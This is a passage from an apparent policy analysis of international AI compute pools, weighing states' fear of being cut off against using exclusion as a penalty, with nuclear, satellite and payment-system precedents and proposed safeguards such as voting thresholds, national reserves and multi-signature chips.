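The encrypted part of Galileo works more like a compute pool, because a government needs permission and keys to use it. Britain had helped pay for and build Galileo, but in 2018, after the Brexit vote, the EU told it that British companies could no longer do the most sensitive security work. Prime Minister Theresa May said Britain would not rely on the encrypted service for defence and would look at building its own system, which would have cost an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion. The government dropped that plan in 2020. Britain could walk away because, as a close US ally, it had the encrypted American signal.

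China had also been a partner in Galileo, agreeing in 2003 to contribute €200 million. Its role shrank after the EU took over the financing, and it never got access to the encrypted service. By then it was already building the second generation of BeiDou, so the disappointment may have strengthened its resolve but didn't prompt the plan.

### Sovereign and pooled AI programmes

Governments have begun to respond to their dependence on foreign AI in similar ways, though most of the programmes are too new to judge. Canada launched its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024, well before the American order of June 2026. The government promised up to C$2 billion, including up to C$1 billion for public supercomputing, C$700 million to encourage private data centres and C$300 million to help researchers and smaller companies pay for compute.

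The Canadian government offered the AI developer Cohere up to C$240 million to buy computing capacity in Canada. Cohere planned to use a new Canadian data centre run by CoreWeave, an American company. The chips would be in Canada, but the US government could still give orders to CoreWeave and would still control the supply of new chips.

The EU is pooling money on a larger scale. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and compared the plan to a CERN for AI. By June that year the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 member states. The partnership of bridge powers that Abecassis and colleagues propose would extend this pooling beyond the EU and aim directly at frontier models. All these plans reduce dependence on foreign operators, but Europe would still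 depend on American chips for now.

Some governments have found a cheaper fallback in Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Once a ministry has the weights and enough chips to run them, no foreign government can withdraw the model in an evening, as Washington did with Anthropic's. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It had based earlier versions on models from Meta and Google.

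An open-weight model protects existing services better than future ones, because the developer may stop publishing new versions. The user also still needs chips, and getting them can be politically sensitive. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI service using Huawei chips and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The government distanced itself from the announcement within about a day. A week earlier, Washington had warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could break American export rules, so, as with SPFS, the backup itself could have brought American penalties.

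The US State Department has responded to these efforts by calling digital sovereignty self-defeating. The argument has some merit, since a country that shuts out the best foreign products will have to use worse ones, and dozens of small national programmes would waste money duplicating work. But the State Department represents the government that can order American companies to cut off foreigners. Its argument is also much stronger against banning foreign services than against building a reserve, because Canada can keep buying American AI while it builds a few data centres.

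Farrell and Newman argued in 2025 that other states had learned to use the economic weapons the United States developed and were now using them against it. Their main example is China, which studied American export controls and built similar institutions before it restricted rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic components. This suggests that a government can also protect itself by controlling something its rivals need, but a compute pool in which several members threatened each other's supplies would be risky for the rest.

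### Which responses were common

| State and system | Response | Did it keep using the shared system? | What it still depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most countries in SWIFT | Stayed | Yes | SWIFT |
| Russia, SPFS | Stayed with a reserve | Yes, except for the banks the EU cut off | Foreign banks willing to deal with it |
| China, CIPS | Stayed and built a partial rival | Yes | SWIFT, for a large share of CIPS messages |
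| European states, INSTEX | Stayed after a workaround failed | Yes | SWIFT and the American market |
| EU, Galileo | Built a rival | Yes, alongside GPS | Very little for basic positioning |
| China, BeiDou | Built a rival | Yes, in civilian devices | Very little for basic positioning |
| Britain, Galileo's encrypted service | Left after the EU limited its role | Only the open signals | The encrypted American signal |
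| Canada, national compute | Stayed with a reserve | Yes | American chips and some American operators |

Only Britain left, and it did so after the EU had reduced its role and when it already had another service. Even the states that built rivals kept the original system available. Past cut-offs, or the fear of them, have therefore mostly led states to build backups. Russia and China might have built theirs anyway, for prestige or industrial policy, so the table can't show how much fear of a cut-off contributed.

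### What carries over to compute

Banks stayed on SWIFT after governments first used it for sanctions, but this is only weak evidence that states would join a compute pool. The banks already relied on SWIFT, while a government considering a pool can decline to join.

A compute pool would also give its members less reason to stay. In Ballis's model, much of what keeps a user in the old network is θD, the benefit of having many other users. For compute, that benefit would be close to zero, which lowers the highest acceptable risk from about 24 per cent to about 5 per cent with the illustrative numbers above. A pool could make up some of the difference by being much more efficient, which is plausible for frontier training but less so for inference.

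A reserve of compute is also expensive. By comparison, a bank that joins CIPS as a precaution needs only some software and a few trained staff, and a phone can use a second navigation system at almost no extra cost. A mid-sized country might want $625 million worth of chips for its own inference. If they stayed useful for five years, they would cost $125 million a year before electricity, buildings and staff. The country would recover a good part of this by running its ordinary services on the chips and using the shared pool only for training. Switzerland similarly kept its own supercomputers while taking part in EuroHPC.

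The largest difference is that a treaty might forbid a compute reserve. Russia needed nobody's permission to start SPFS, and the Americans who disliked Galileo could only negotiate over its signals. Under the MIRI draft, a member could keep a reserve at home, but it would be monitored by the governments it was meant to guard against. That may be tolerable if those governments can't also switch it off. The IOCCR would largely rule out a reserve, even though that is the response worried governments have usually chosen.

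None of the states in the table gave up its own capacity to join a shared system. Many small countries might still do so, since most SWIFT members have no serious alternative and have stayed despite the cutoffs. But Russia, China and the EU all insisted on having some capacity of their own, and a compute agreement would need China and probably the EU far more than it would need most of the countries with nothing to give up.

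## Exclusion as the penalty for breaking the rules

A compute agreement could reassure wary governments by guaranteeing that no member would ever be cut off. But the other members would then have little to use against a member that hid a dangerous AI project, apart from protests, trade sanctions and force. Trade sanctions can fail against a determined government. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions.

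Cutting off a state's compute punishes it and stops it from finishing its training run. It also protects the members that obey. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that cautious states will hesitate to join an agreement if less careful ones can overtake them, and that firms outside the agreement could undercut those that pay for compliance. A member that broke the rules and kept its compute would have the same advantages over those that obeyed.

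### Three ways to make access conditional

The IOCCR plan would have three levels of penalty. A state would lose access to the most advanced models for a minor violation and to all advanced models for a more serious one. For the most serious violations, the organisation would reduce the state's access to compute in general. Violations could include dangerous uses of AI that get past the organisation's filters, AI work outside the supervised sites, and refusing an inspection. Harsher penalties would need larger majorities, but a minority of members could bypass this requirement by using the separate off-switch.

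The first step is fairly mild, since a country's hospitals could keep using older models. The last step could stop nearly all AI use in the country, because the organisation would hold most of the chips. The organisation could do this without sending anyone into the country, which is the plan's main advantage over force.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes letting owners keep their chips but putting conditions on new purchases. An international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check whether each country's regulation meets them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", the chip-producing states would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country that failed the check until it complied. The proposal follows the example of the NPT, whose members may not export nuclear material to states without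 international safeguards.

This penalty works slowly. A country that failed the check would keep the chips it had, but Belfield argues that it would soon fall behind, because advanced chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. Until then, the country could still do a lot with its old chips, including finishing the training run that led to the penalty. Belfield also discusses remote off-switches, which would make the penalty take effect much faster.

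Belfield concedes that his agreement might encourage smuggling, antagonise China and create a resented divide between states allowed to have advanced chips and those that are not. He replies that American export controls already deny China these chips, whereas his agreement would offer it a way to regain access. That is a fair point, but he also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, in which case the Chinese government would have to ask its rivals to certify that it was safe.

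The MIRI draft treats members and outsiders differently. If the governing council finds that a member has broken the agreement, it can impose extra monitoring, require the member to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". These actions range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

States outside the agreement would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, whether or not they had done anything dangerous. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries and use finished models over the internet, unless members banned either. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes that members block imports of outsiders' AI services. As an incentive to join, it would offer access to members' computing clusters for socially useful work.

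A member can't escape a penalty by leaving the treaty with its chips. Before its withdrawal notice ran out, it would have to either move every cluster above the 16-chip limit to a place outside its territory that the council approves, or permanently disable it. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in earlier treaties.

### One switch for two purposes

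The technology that enforces a safety penalty can also enforce a political sanction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip's permission to run expires after a fixed number of operations instead of a fixed time. A central authority could refuse to renew that permission because the owner had ignored safety rules, because of the owner's legal status, or because the chip had come under new export controls. The paper presents this flexibility as an advantage, but the chip stops in the same way whatever the reason, and its owner has to trust the authority's explanation.

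The Biden administration's short-lived licensing framework based access mostly on political relations, though such rules could in principle depend on safety alone. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the framework gave 18 close allies preferential access and placed near-total restrictions on countries under arms embargoes. A country under embargo would have had little chance of improving its access by running safer laboratories.

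Even when access depends on compliance, governments can make exceptions for countries they favour. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most nuclear exports, normally requires any customer that the NPT doesn't recognise as a nuclear-weapon state to accept inspections of all its nuclear facilities. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Members of a chip agreement modelled on the nuclear rules could make similar exceptions.

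The accuser may also be a rival of the accused, since rivals have the strongest reason to spy on each other. The MIRI draft relies heavily on members' own intelligence services to find secret projects. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used intelligence from its members when it investigated undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. If an agreement ignored evidence from hostile governments, it would miss violations, so it needs a way to check that evidence.

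### An accusation during a border dispute

Suppose a mid-sized member of the MIRI agreement keeps 1,000 H100s at a declared site, where they run models for its hospitals. In March its troops occupy a valley that an American ally also claims. In April the United States accuses the member of having used the chips for an undeclared training run in January, and wants it cut off. The evidence is thermal images and electricity records showing that the chips were busy for 20 days.

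An H100 can perform 990 × 10^12 operations a second at the precision the draft uses. Over 20 days, or about 1.73 million seconds, 1,000 of them could perform

1,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 1.73 × 10^6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations.

A training run of that size would break the draft's ban on runs above 10^24. If the chips worked at half that speed, which is common in training, the run would have been legal only with the inspectors' approval. If the chips were serving hospitals, the country did nothing wrong. Inspectors can't reliably tell these cases apart from electricity records alone.

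The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the accusation and five days to explain itself. The United States could then ask for a challenge inspection, which China would also have to approve. The accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours to inspectors acceptable to both it and its accuser. The inspectors could look for logs and saved copies of a model, but after three months somebody might have deleted them.

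An outsider who wanted to know whether Washington was acting over AI or over the valley would need several facts.

| What to find out | Suggests a safety penalty | Suggests pressure over the valley |
|---|---|---|
| When Washington got the evidence | Shortly before it made the accusation | In January, but it kept quiet until the troops moved |
| Who can check the evidence | The technical body has the raw records | Washington shares only its conclusions |
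| What Washington asked for first | An inspection | A cut-off |
| How it treated similar cases | It sought the same penalty for an ally | It let an ally off with a warning |
| What it wants to cut off | Training | All compute, including the hospitals' |
| What would restore access | Handing over the model and accepting more inspections | Leaving the valley |

When a country is accused of a violation during a dispute, the timing is only limited evidence that the accusation is false. Intelligence services watch a country more closely once its troops move, so they are more likely to find a real violation then. A government that expects a war also has more reason to start a secret project.

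The terms for restoring access are probably the best evidence of a sanction's real purpose. A state that takes protective actions under the MIRI draft must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, and may not use the actions as a pretext for taking territory. If the country met the published conditions and Washington kept up the pressure, other members would notice. But Washington could state its real demand in private, and these duties don't apply to the council's milder penalties.

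Washington's motives may also be mixed. It might welcome the leverage and still be right about the training run, so an outsider has to judge separately whether the run took place and whether Washington would have sought the same penalty without the dispute.

The outcome would depend on the agreement's design as well as the evidence. In the MIRI council, Beijing could block the inspection to protect a friendly country, even one that had broken the rules. Washington could also take protective actions on its own if it had "credible evidence". The council would review those actions, but because it acts by consensus, Washington could block a finding against itself.

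In the IOCCR, enough governments might vote for a light penalty on weak evidence, but not for a harsh one, though some would vote according to their view of the border. Belfield's agency would separate the finding from the accuser more clearly, because its own inspectors would judge compliance. The exporting governments could still stop selling chips to the country without waiting for the inspectors.

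### How the IAEA has used its penalties

The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that governments don't divert material to weapons. Under its founding statute, inspectors report violations through the director-general to a board of governors, which now has 35 member states. If the board finds that a state has not complied, it tells the state to correct the problem and reports it to the other members and the United Nations. If the state doesn't correct the problem within a reasonable time, the board can curtail or suspend assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment. If the board recommends it, the General Conference, in which all members sit, can vote by a two-thirds majority to suspend a persistent violator's membership rights.

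The International Atomic Energy Agency's board has found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria in non-compliance, but it has seldom cut assistance. In June 1994 it suspended non-medical aid to North Korea, which left the agency three days later. In 2007, after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the board stopped or reduced 22 of the agency's 55 aid projects there, but Iran kept enriching uranium. The agency's General Conference seems never to have suspended a member's rights for breaking its safeguards agreement.

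The conference acted more readily in political disputes. In 1979 it rejected the credentials of South Africa's delegation, largely because of apartheid. In 1981 it suspended technical assistance to Israel, which had bombed an Iraqi reactor under IAEA inspection but had not broken a safeguards agreement of its own. In 1982 it rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, and the United States walked out and stopped taking part for several months. The conference could reject credentials without finding that a state had broken inspection rules, much as CERN could let Russia's agreement expire without such a finding.

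The board's treatment of similar cases is harder to judge. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant, whereas it found Iran non-compliant the following year. Critics saw favouritism towards an American ally. But South Korea's experiments involved less than a gram of material and the country cooperated with the inspectors, while Iran had hidden a much larger programme for 18 years.

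A finding can also have consequences that the agency doesn't control. On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, with Russia and China voting against. The next day, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack, and Iran soon suspended cooperation with it. Israel had probably planned the strikes well before the vote, but a government considering whether to admit inspectors would still notice that the attack followed the finding.

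The IAEA's penalties are a poor guide to how much a compute cut-off would hurt a violator. The agency mostly provides technical help, such as support for cancer treatment and farming, which a state with its own centrifuges can do without. A compute pool would control the resource the violator needed. The agency's history is more useful as evidence of how governments vote, and they have rarely imposed even weak penalties for breaking the rules.

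### Weighing the two errors

An agreement can exclude an innocent member or leave a guilty one unpunished. Suppose a pool has 50 members, and each year one of them runs a secret project. Its monitoring flags 80 per cent of secret projects and 5 per cent of honest members. In an average year it would flag 0.8 guilty members and 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 innocent ones, so about three-quarters of those flagged would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises when violations are rare.

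If the pool excluded everyone it accused, an honest member would face a 5 per cent risk each year of being cut off by mistake. In the basic case of the joining rule, membership stops being worthwhile when the yearly risk of a cut-off reaches 10 per cent. Mistakes alone would account for half of that, before counting any risk of being cut off for political reasons.

Now suppose inspectors check each accusation first, clearing nine in ten innocent members but also, by mistake, one in ten guilty ones. An honest member's risk of punishment falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a violator's only from 80 to 72 per cent. With a switching loss of $40 billion, the expected penalty for cheating drops from $32 billion to $28.8 billion. Checking therefore protects honest members and weakens deterrence only slightly, provided the inspectors are competent and have access.

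However, a dangerous run could finish before the inspection does. To prevent this, a pool can pause the suspicious job at once and leave the member's other compute running until the inspectors finish. A pause needs much less proof than exclusion because a mistaken pause only delays an innocent member, while a mistaken exclusion could impose the whole switching loss on it.

If exclusion always removed the danger, someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might reasonably accept many wrongful exclusions to prevent one missed project. Exclusion would remove the danger in the IOCCR, where members don't hold the chips themselves. But a state that keeps its chips at home can respond by expelling the inspectors, and a state that never joined has no inspectors in the first place. If a pool excludes members too readily, more dangerous projects may end up where it can't see them, and the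 remaining members would again have to rely on sabotage and force to stop them.

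## Guarantees of access and what each protects against

A government that fears a cut-off could ask for guarantees before it joins a compute pool. Buyers of nuclear fuel have sought such guarantees for decades. Most countries with reactors buy enriched uranium abroad, and a seller might withhold it for political reasons. A country could avoid that risk by building its own enrichment plant, but with small changes the plant could also make material for bombs. Supplier governments have therefore tried to offer an assurance of supply, which promises continued access even if a supplier withholds fuel for political reasons.

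### Tarapur and Eurodif

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply India's Tarapur power station with enriched uranium for 30 years. In return, India promised to use no other enriched uranium there, according to *Reported decision of United States Government to terminate nuclear fuel supply agreement* (1981), a record of proceedings in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. A member of an exclusive compute pool would similarly give up alternative sources in exchange for a long contract.

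India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a different reactor, so India had not misused the Tarapur fuel. But the next year American deliveries began to arrive late. In 1978 Congress passed a law requiring buyers to open all their nuclear sites to international inspection from September 1980. India refused, arguing that the law could not change an agreement made in 1963.

In 1980 President Carter overruled the American nuclear regulator to approve two shipments of nuclear fuel to India, and he called half a dozen senators to save the sale of about 38 tonnes, ThePrint recounts. The Christian Science Monitor's *India, US likely to part ways on nuclear accord* reports that the Senate let the sale through by two votes. By April 1981 only one shipment had arrived. India had asked for a formal assurance of uninterrupted supply. American officials replied that the agreement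 made this unnecessary, but indicated informally that more fuel would be hard to get.

A second supplier gives limited protection if it is a close ally of the first. The United States urged other suppliers to stop nuclear exports to India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010). In July 1982 it proposed France as a substitute supplier for Tarapur, on the terms of the 1963 agreement. But by October, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982), France also wanted safeguards to continue after 1993, a condition India had already refused to accept from the United States. France eventually delivered the fuel, but the Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief by an American group opposed to the spread of nuclear weapons, argued that Washington could still suspend deliveries through France.

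Tarapur was partly a penalty for India's nuclear test, so it isn't a pure case of political denial. Still, it shows that a signed agreement with the supplier's own government can fail. The American president wanted to honour the agreement, but Congress had changed the conditions.

Iran's dispute with France is a closer match for a compute pool because it concerned a shared plant on another state's territory. Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain founded the enrichment company Eurodif in 1973. France hosted the plant, and its partners helped pay for it. *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974, which would have entitled Iran to buy 10 per cent of the plant's output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

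After the revolution of 1979, Iran's new government cancelled the arrangement because Ayatollah Khomeini at first had no interest in nuclear power. Iran and France argued over the money until the end of 1991, when Iran recovered $1.6 billion in principal and interest. By then Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was under Western sanctions at the time.

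According to FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, Iran still owned 10 per cent of the plant, through a 40 per cent stake in a company that owned 25 per cent of Eurodif, but never received any enriched uranium. Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as a reason to enrich uranium at home. They leave out that their own government had cancelled. This makes the episode weak evidence that France would have cut off a partner that kept paying. Still, French law alone governed the plant, and Iran's shares gave it no way to get the fuel out.

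### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's board approved a fuel bank in December 2010, and it opened in October 2019. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, that is enough to fill a typical large reactor once or partially reload it three times. Donors pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036. A third of that came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation backed by the investor Warren Buffett, and the United States and the EU promised most of the rest.

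According to the IAEA, a country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it can't get fuel on the market or in any other way. The country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its declared nuclear material to inspection. The agency must have concluded that the country has not diverted any of that material, and the agency's board must not be considering any safeguards issue involving the country. Harvey explains in *From Theory to Reality* that the agency's director-general decides whether a country meets the conditions, so the board doesn't vote on each request.

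In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply* (2009), Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, doubted that the director-general could make this decision. Goldschmidt pointed out that the bank covers only disruptions that are neither technical nor commercial. To tell whether a disruption qualifies, the director-general would have to know what the fuel contract required and who had broken it. The agency doesn't see those contracts, and the arbitrators who normally settle such disputes can take months or years.

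John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, raised a more basic objection. He noted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010) that nobody had explained why governments that denied a law-abiding country fuel would then supply it through the IAEA. The bank's design addresses part of this objection, because the agency already owns the uranium and doesn't need the donors' agreement to release it. By contrast, Russia keeps 120 tonnes in Siberia under a separate scheme, and the agency's director-general has to ask Russia to deliver it. But even the agency's own uranium is stored at a plant that operates under Kazakh law and has to leave Kazakhstan through Russia or China.

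Many developing countries disliked the idea because they feared that an assured supply would become an excuse to restrict their right to enrich uranium. At a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2010, the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than 100 countries, rejected attempts to use the alleged "sensitivity" of peaceful nuclear work as a reason to discourage it. Its members held 14 of the 35 seats on the IAEA board. The board approved the bank only in a form that preserved their rights. A country may use it without giving up enrichment or accepting the stricter inspections of the agency's Additional Protocol.

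No country has used the bank, and the host plant reports no requests for fuel since 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. That may only mean that the ordinary market works well, and it does not show whether the director-general would release fuel to a country that a powerful member wanted to punish. It is also hard to tell whether the bank has persuaded any country not to enrich uranium. Harvey expected it to have no influence on a government that wanted enrichment for prestige or as a route to weapons.

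### Why uranium is easier to guarantee

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI is general-purpose, developed by private companies, and hard to detect. Hatz replies that such differences can make a precedent useful by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI. A fuel bank is a good example of such a precedent.

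The 90 tonnes of uranium in Kazakhstan can be stored for decades if somebody maintains the cylinders, and a reactor with fresh fuel can run for a year or more while officials consider a request. The first delivery to the bank took over four weeks, which hardly matters on that timescale. Unused computing time can't be stored, and a hospital that loses access to its AI models needs replacements the same day. A guarantee for inference therefore has to take effect without waiting for anyone to judge the motives behind a cut-off.

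Chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile, as Belfield argues. A compute bank modelled on the fuel bank would have to replace its unused chips every few years. The closest equivalent to a uranium stockpile is a stored copy of a finished model, which works as long as there are chips to run it.

The countries that accepted the fuel bank kept the right to build their own plants and to buy on an open market. The IOCCR would ask its members to give up most of their own chips and would control the main alternative supply, so its guarantees would have to be much stronger than the fuel bank's to offer the same security.

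### A closed list of grounds for exclusion

A charter could list the only grounds for denying a member compute, such as an undeclared training run or a refused inspection. This restriction would be of little use unless it applied to every way a member could lose access. A restriction on expulsion alone would not have stopped CERN from letting an agreement expire or the EU from requiring Switzerland to meet a condition unrelated to computing.

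Inspectors could still delay a job without giving a reason. The charter could set a deadline for their decision and send any application still undecided by then to an independent panel. Approving overdue applications automatically would be simpler, but a dangerous run might then go ahead because the inspectors were short of staff. The panel should decide only whether the member had broken the rules. If it also had to decide why another government wanted the member out, it would face the problem Goldschmidt saw in the fuel bank.

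No list of safety grounds can cover every danger in advance. Members could allow a pause of, say, 30 days for an unlisted danger, which would lapse unless they added the danger to the list for everyone. A hostile government could still dishonestly cite a listed ground. The list also does not bind a host state or chip supplier that has not agreed to it.

### High voting thresholds without a veto

Suppose a pool of 90 states requires three-quarters of the votes to exclude a member and gives no state a veto. Exclusion would take 68 votes, so any 23 states could prevent it. The 27 EU members could then protect a state but couldn't expel one by themselves. This protection depends on each state having one vote. If votes were allocated in proportion to compute, the United States would have about three-quarters of them and might be able to exclude a member alone.

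A veto would protect members with a powerful ally better than the three-quarters rule does, but it would do nothing for members without one, and a single ally could shield a state that was secretly training a dangerous model. Under the three-quarters rule, a violator needs 23 allies. That is harder to arrange, but a large bloc could do it, which is the rule's main weakness for enforcement. The United States and China might also refuse to join a body that could outvote them.

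The voting threshold would also have to apply to the keys for any remote off-switch, or a minority could bypass the vote. One inspector's refusal can be enough to stop a training run, so the charter could instead require refusals from two of three inspectors, each from a different bloc. Some runs that a single careful inspector would have stopped would then go ahead.

### Notice periods and the right to retrieve weights and data

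A year's notice would give a member time to install other models on other chips. The pool could still stop a suspicious training run at once and apply the notice period only to everyday inference. This would weaken enforcement only a little if the danger came from training, but a year would be far too long to wait if it came from a model already in use.

A right to retrieve weights and data is most useful before a dispute starts. Once a host state has ordered the operator to stop serving a member, the operator may also refuse to hand over the member's files. The member should therefore copy its data home every night and its models whenever there is a new version.

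For safety reasons, some pools would forbid members to take model weights home. Secure chips could partly solve this problem by decrypting a model only inside particular machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a state could have private, irrevocable use of such a model without being able to alter it or pass it on. However, nobody could withdraw the model if it later proved dangerous.

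Data can also have legal protection abroad. In February 2025 France and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework for a one-gigawatt AI data centre in France for the Emirates, along with virtual "data embassies" in both countries, according to Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*. The country hosting a data embassy treats the foreign state's data somewhat like the papers in that state's embassy. This may protect the data from seizure, but the host could still cut off the servers' electricity.

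### Facilities in rival host states

A pool could put its sites in countries that are unlikely to all cut off the same member. If one host closed its site, the work would move to the others. This suits inference, which an operator can divide among sites fairly easily. A large training run needs most of its chips close together, so a closure could still interrupt it, and the member would have to resume it elsewhere from a saved copy.

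The pool would need spare capacity. If *n* sites share the work equally and any one of them may fail, the total capacity has to be

n/(n − 1) times the normal load.

A pool with two equal sites would need 40,000 H100s, at a cost of $1.25 billion in 2025 prices, to keep 20,000 available if one site was cut off. With three sites it would need 30,000, and with five, 25,000. But hosts that would act together count as one. Five sites in five NATO countries might give no more protection against an American demand than a single site, as France's conditions for Tarapur suggest. If there are two main blocs, the pool would probably have to pay for double the capacity it wants to keep available.

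American export controls make this even harder. A site in China couldn't lawfully receive the most advanced American chips without a licence, so it would have to use Chinese chips, which are scarcer. That would at least give the pool a second supplier. Enforcement would be weaker, because a host might shelter a violator it was friendly with. The pool would also have to guard copies of every model in more places.

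In 2008 Germany proposed another way to limit a host's power. A state would hand over sovereign and administrative rights to a piece of land, and the IAEA would supervise a shared enrichment plant there. Harvey considered this a distant prospect. The arrangement would remove the host's legal authority over the site, but the power lines and roads serving the plant would still cross the host's territory.

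### Chips that need several states' signatures

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, so that states can verify and enforce claims about how AI chips are used without exposing private details. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything entering and leaving it. If somebody tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys. The second processor could prove facts about a job, for example that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules by refusing to run forbidden jobs. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could hold the power to change those rules. If a group of states held it, the chip would accept new rules only once enough of them had signed.

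The rules would normally be the same for everyone, so a state that wanted to harm one member would have to change them for all. An operating licence is more dangerous, because an authority can refuse to renew it for a particular owner. How dangerous it is depends on how many signatures a valid licence needs. If *n* states can sign and *k* signatures are enough, then

n − k + 1 states

must refuse before the chip stops. With five possible signatories, a rule that all five must sign lets any one of them turn the chip off. If three signatures are enough, three states have to refuse. If one is enough, all five have to agree on a shutdown, which is the arrangement that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests to limit abuse. The price is that one friendly signatory can keep a violator's chips running.

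Updates create a similar risk. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install new software every three months or stop working. If new software needed signatures from four of five states, any two could halt every chip in the system by refusing to sign. Instead of stopping, the chips could fall back on basic permissions that nobody can withdraw, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. These might allow any work on small clusters and the use of models that authorities had approved as safe. A hospital could keep running such a model through any dispute. But no one could reliably correct a mistake in these permissions later, even if somebody found a dangerous use for an approved model.

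*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also discusses the opposite arrangement, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' compute. Countries that were falling behind could then press the leaders to slow down or share technology. A small state outside the main blocs would not gain this leverage, and more governments would be able to disable its compute.

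The technology is several years away, and it can't stop a host from cutting the power or a supplier from withholding new chips. It also binds some states more than others, because only a state that makes its own chips could gradually leave the system by producing ordinary ones.

### A permitted national reserve

A domestic reserve of chips protects a state against more kinds of cut-off than any other guarantee, because the chips are on its own territory and keep running even if it loses access to the pool. The reserve also reduces what others can demand by threatening a cut-off. The agreement would have to explicitly allow the reserve and exempt it from remote off-switches.

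The size of the reserve matters most for enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes an approach in which an agreement sets the amount of compute at which a violation becomes possible and requires verification of everything above it. A reserve large enough for a country's hospitals and ministries would be far above any such threshold. At the speed that the MIRI draft assumes, a government with 20,000 H100s could break the draft's limit of 10^24 operations about 14 hours after expelling its inspectors.

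The state could make its reserve less suitable for training by dividing the chips into small clusters with slow connections between them. The clusters could still answer users' questions but could hardly train a large model together. Alternatively, the state could buy chips designed for inference, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cautions that owners could probably adapt today's inference chips for training, so manufacturers would have to design new ones. Inspectors would still need to visit in either case.

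Export controls would weaken the reserve slowly, because a supplier can refuse to replace chips but can't recall those already delivered. After about five years, the reserve would be old and shrinking.

### Mutual supply pledges

Industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency after the oil crisis of 1973. Most members hold emergency stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net oil imports, and all promise to act together when supplies fail. Under the founding treaty, a member that loses at least 7 per cent of its normal oil supply can call on the others to share theirs. Sharing spreads the shortage from an embargo against one member across all of them. Just Security recommends a similar arrangement for AI and notes that none exists yet.

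Members of a compute agreement could use part of their capacity for research that can wait and interrupt it in an emergency, so they wouldn't need to keep chips idle. Suppose ten states have 20,000 H100s each and promise 10 per cent to any member that loses its access. The other nine would provide 9 × 2,000 = 18,000 chips, or 90 per cent of what the member had lost. If two members were cut off together, the remaining eight would provide 16,000 chips, so each would get 8,000, or only 40 per cent of what it had lost. Help could arrive within hours if the partners already held copies of the member's models and data.

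The pledge would protect members least against a powerful government. A member of a compute pool might need help against another member, whereas the International Energy Agency's members mostly feared suppliers outside their group. A partner that helped a state under American restrictions could lose its own supply of chips, and a similar kind of threat led big European companies to leave Iran in 2018. The pledge would also weaken penalties if it covered members that had broken the rules. Partners would need an agreed finding before they could refuse to help, so a violator might keep its services until the inspectors had finished.

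### Promises the supplier has to sign

None of these promises binds the United States unless it signs them, because under the general law of treaties an agreement creates no duties for a state that hasn't consented to it. Suppose ten countries build a pool in Switzerland without the United States, and their charter forbids denying any member compute. If the United States then refuses a licence for the pool's next chips because it dislikes one member, it hasn't breached the charter, and the other nine members have no one to sue over the refusal.

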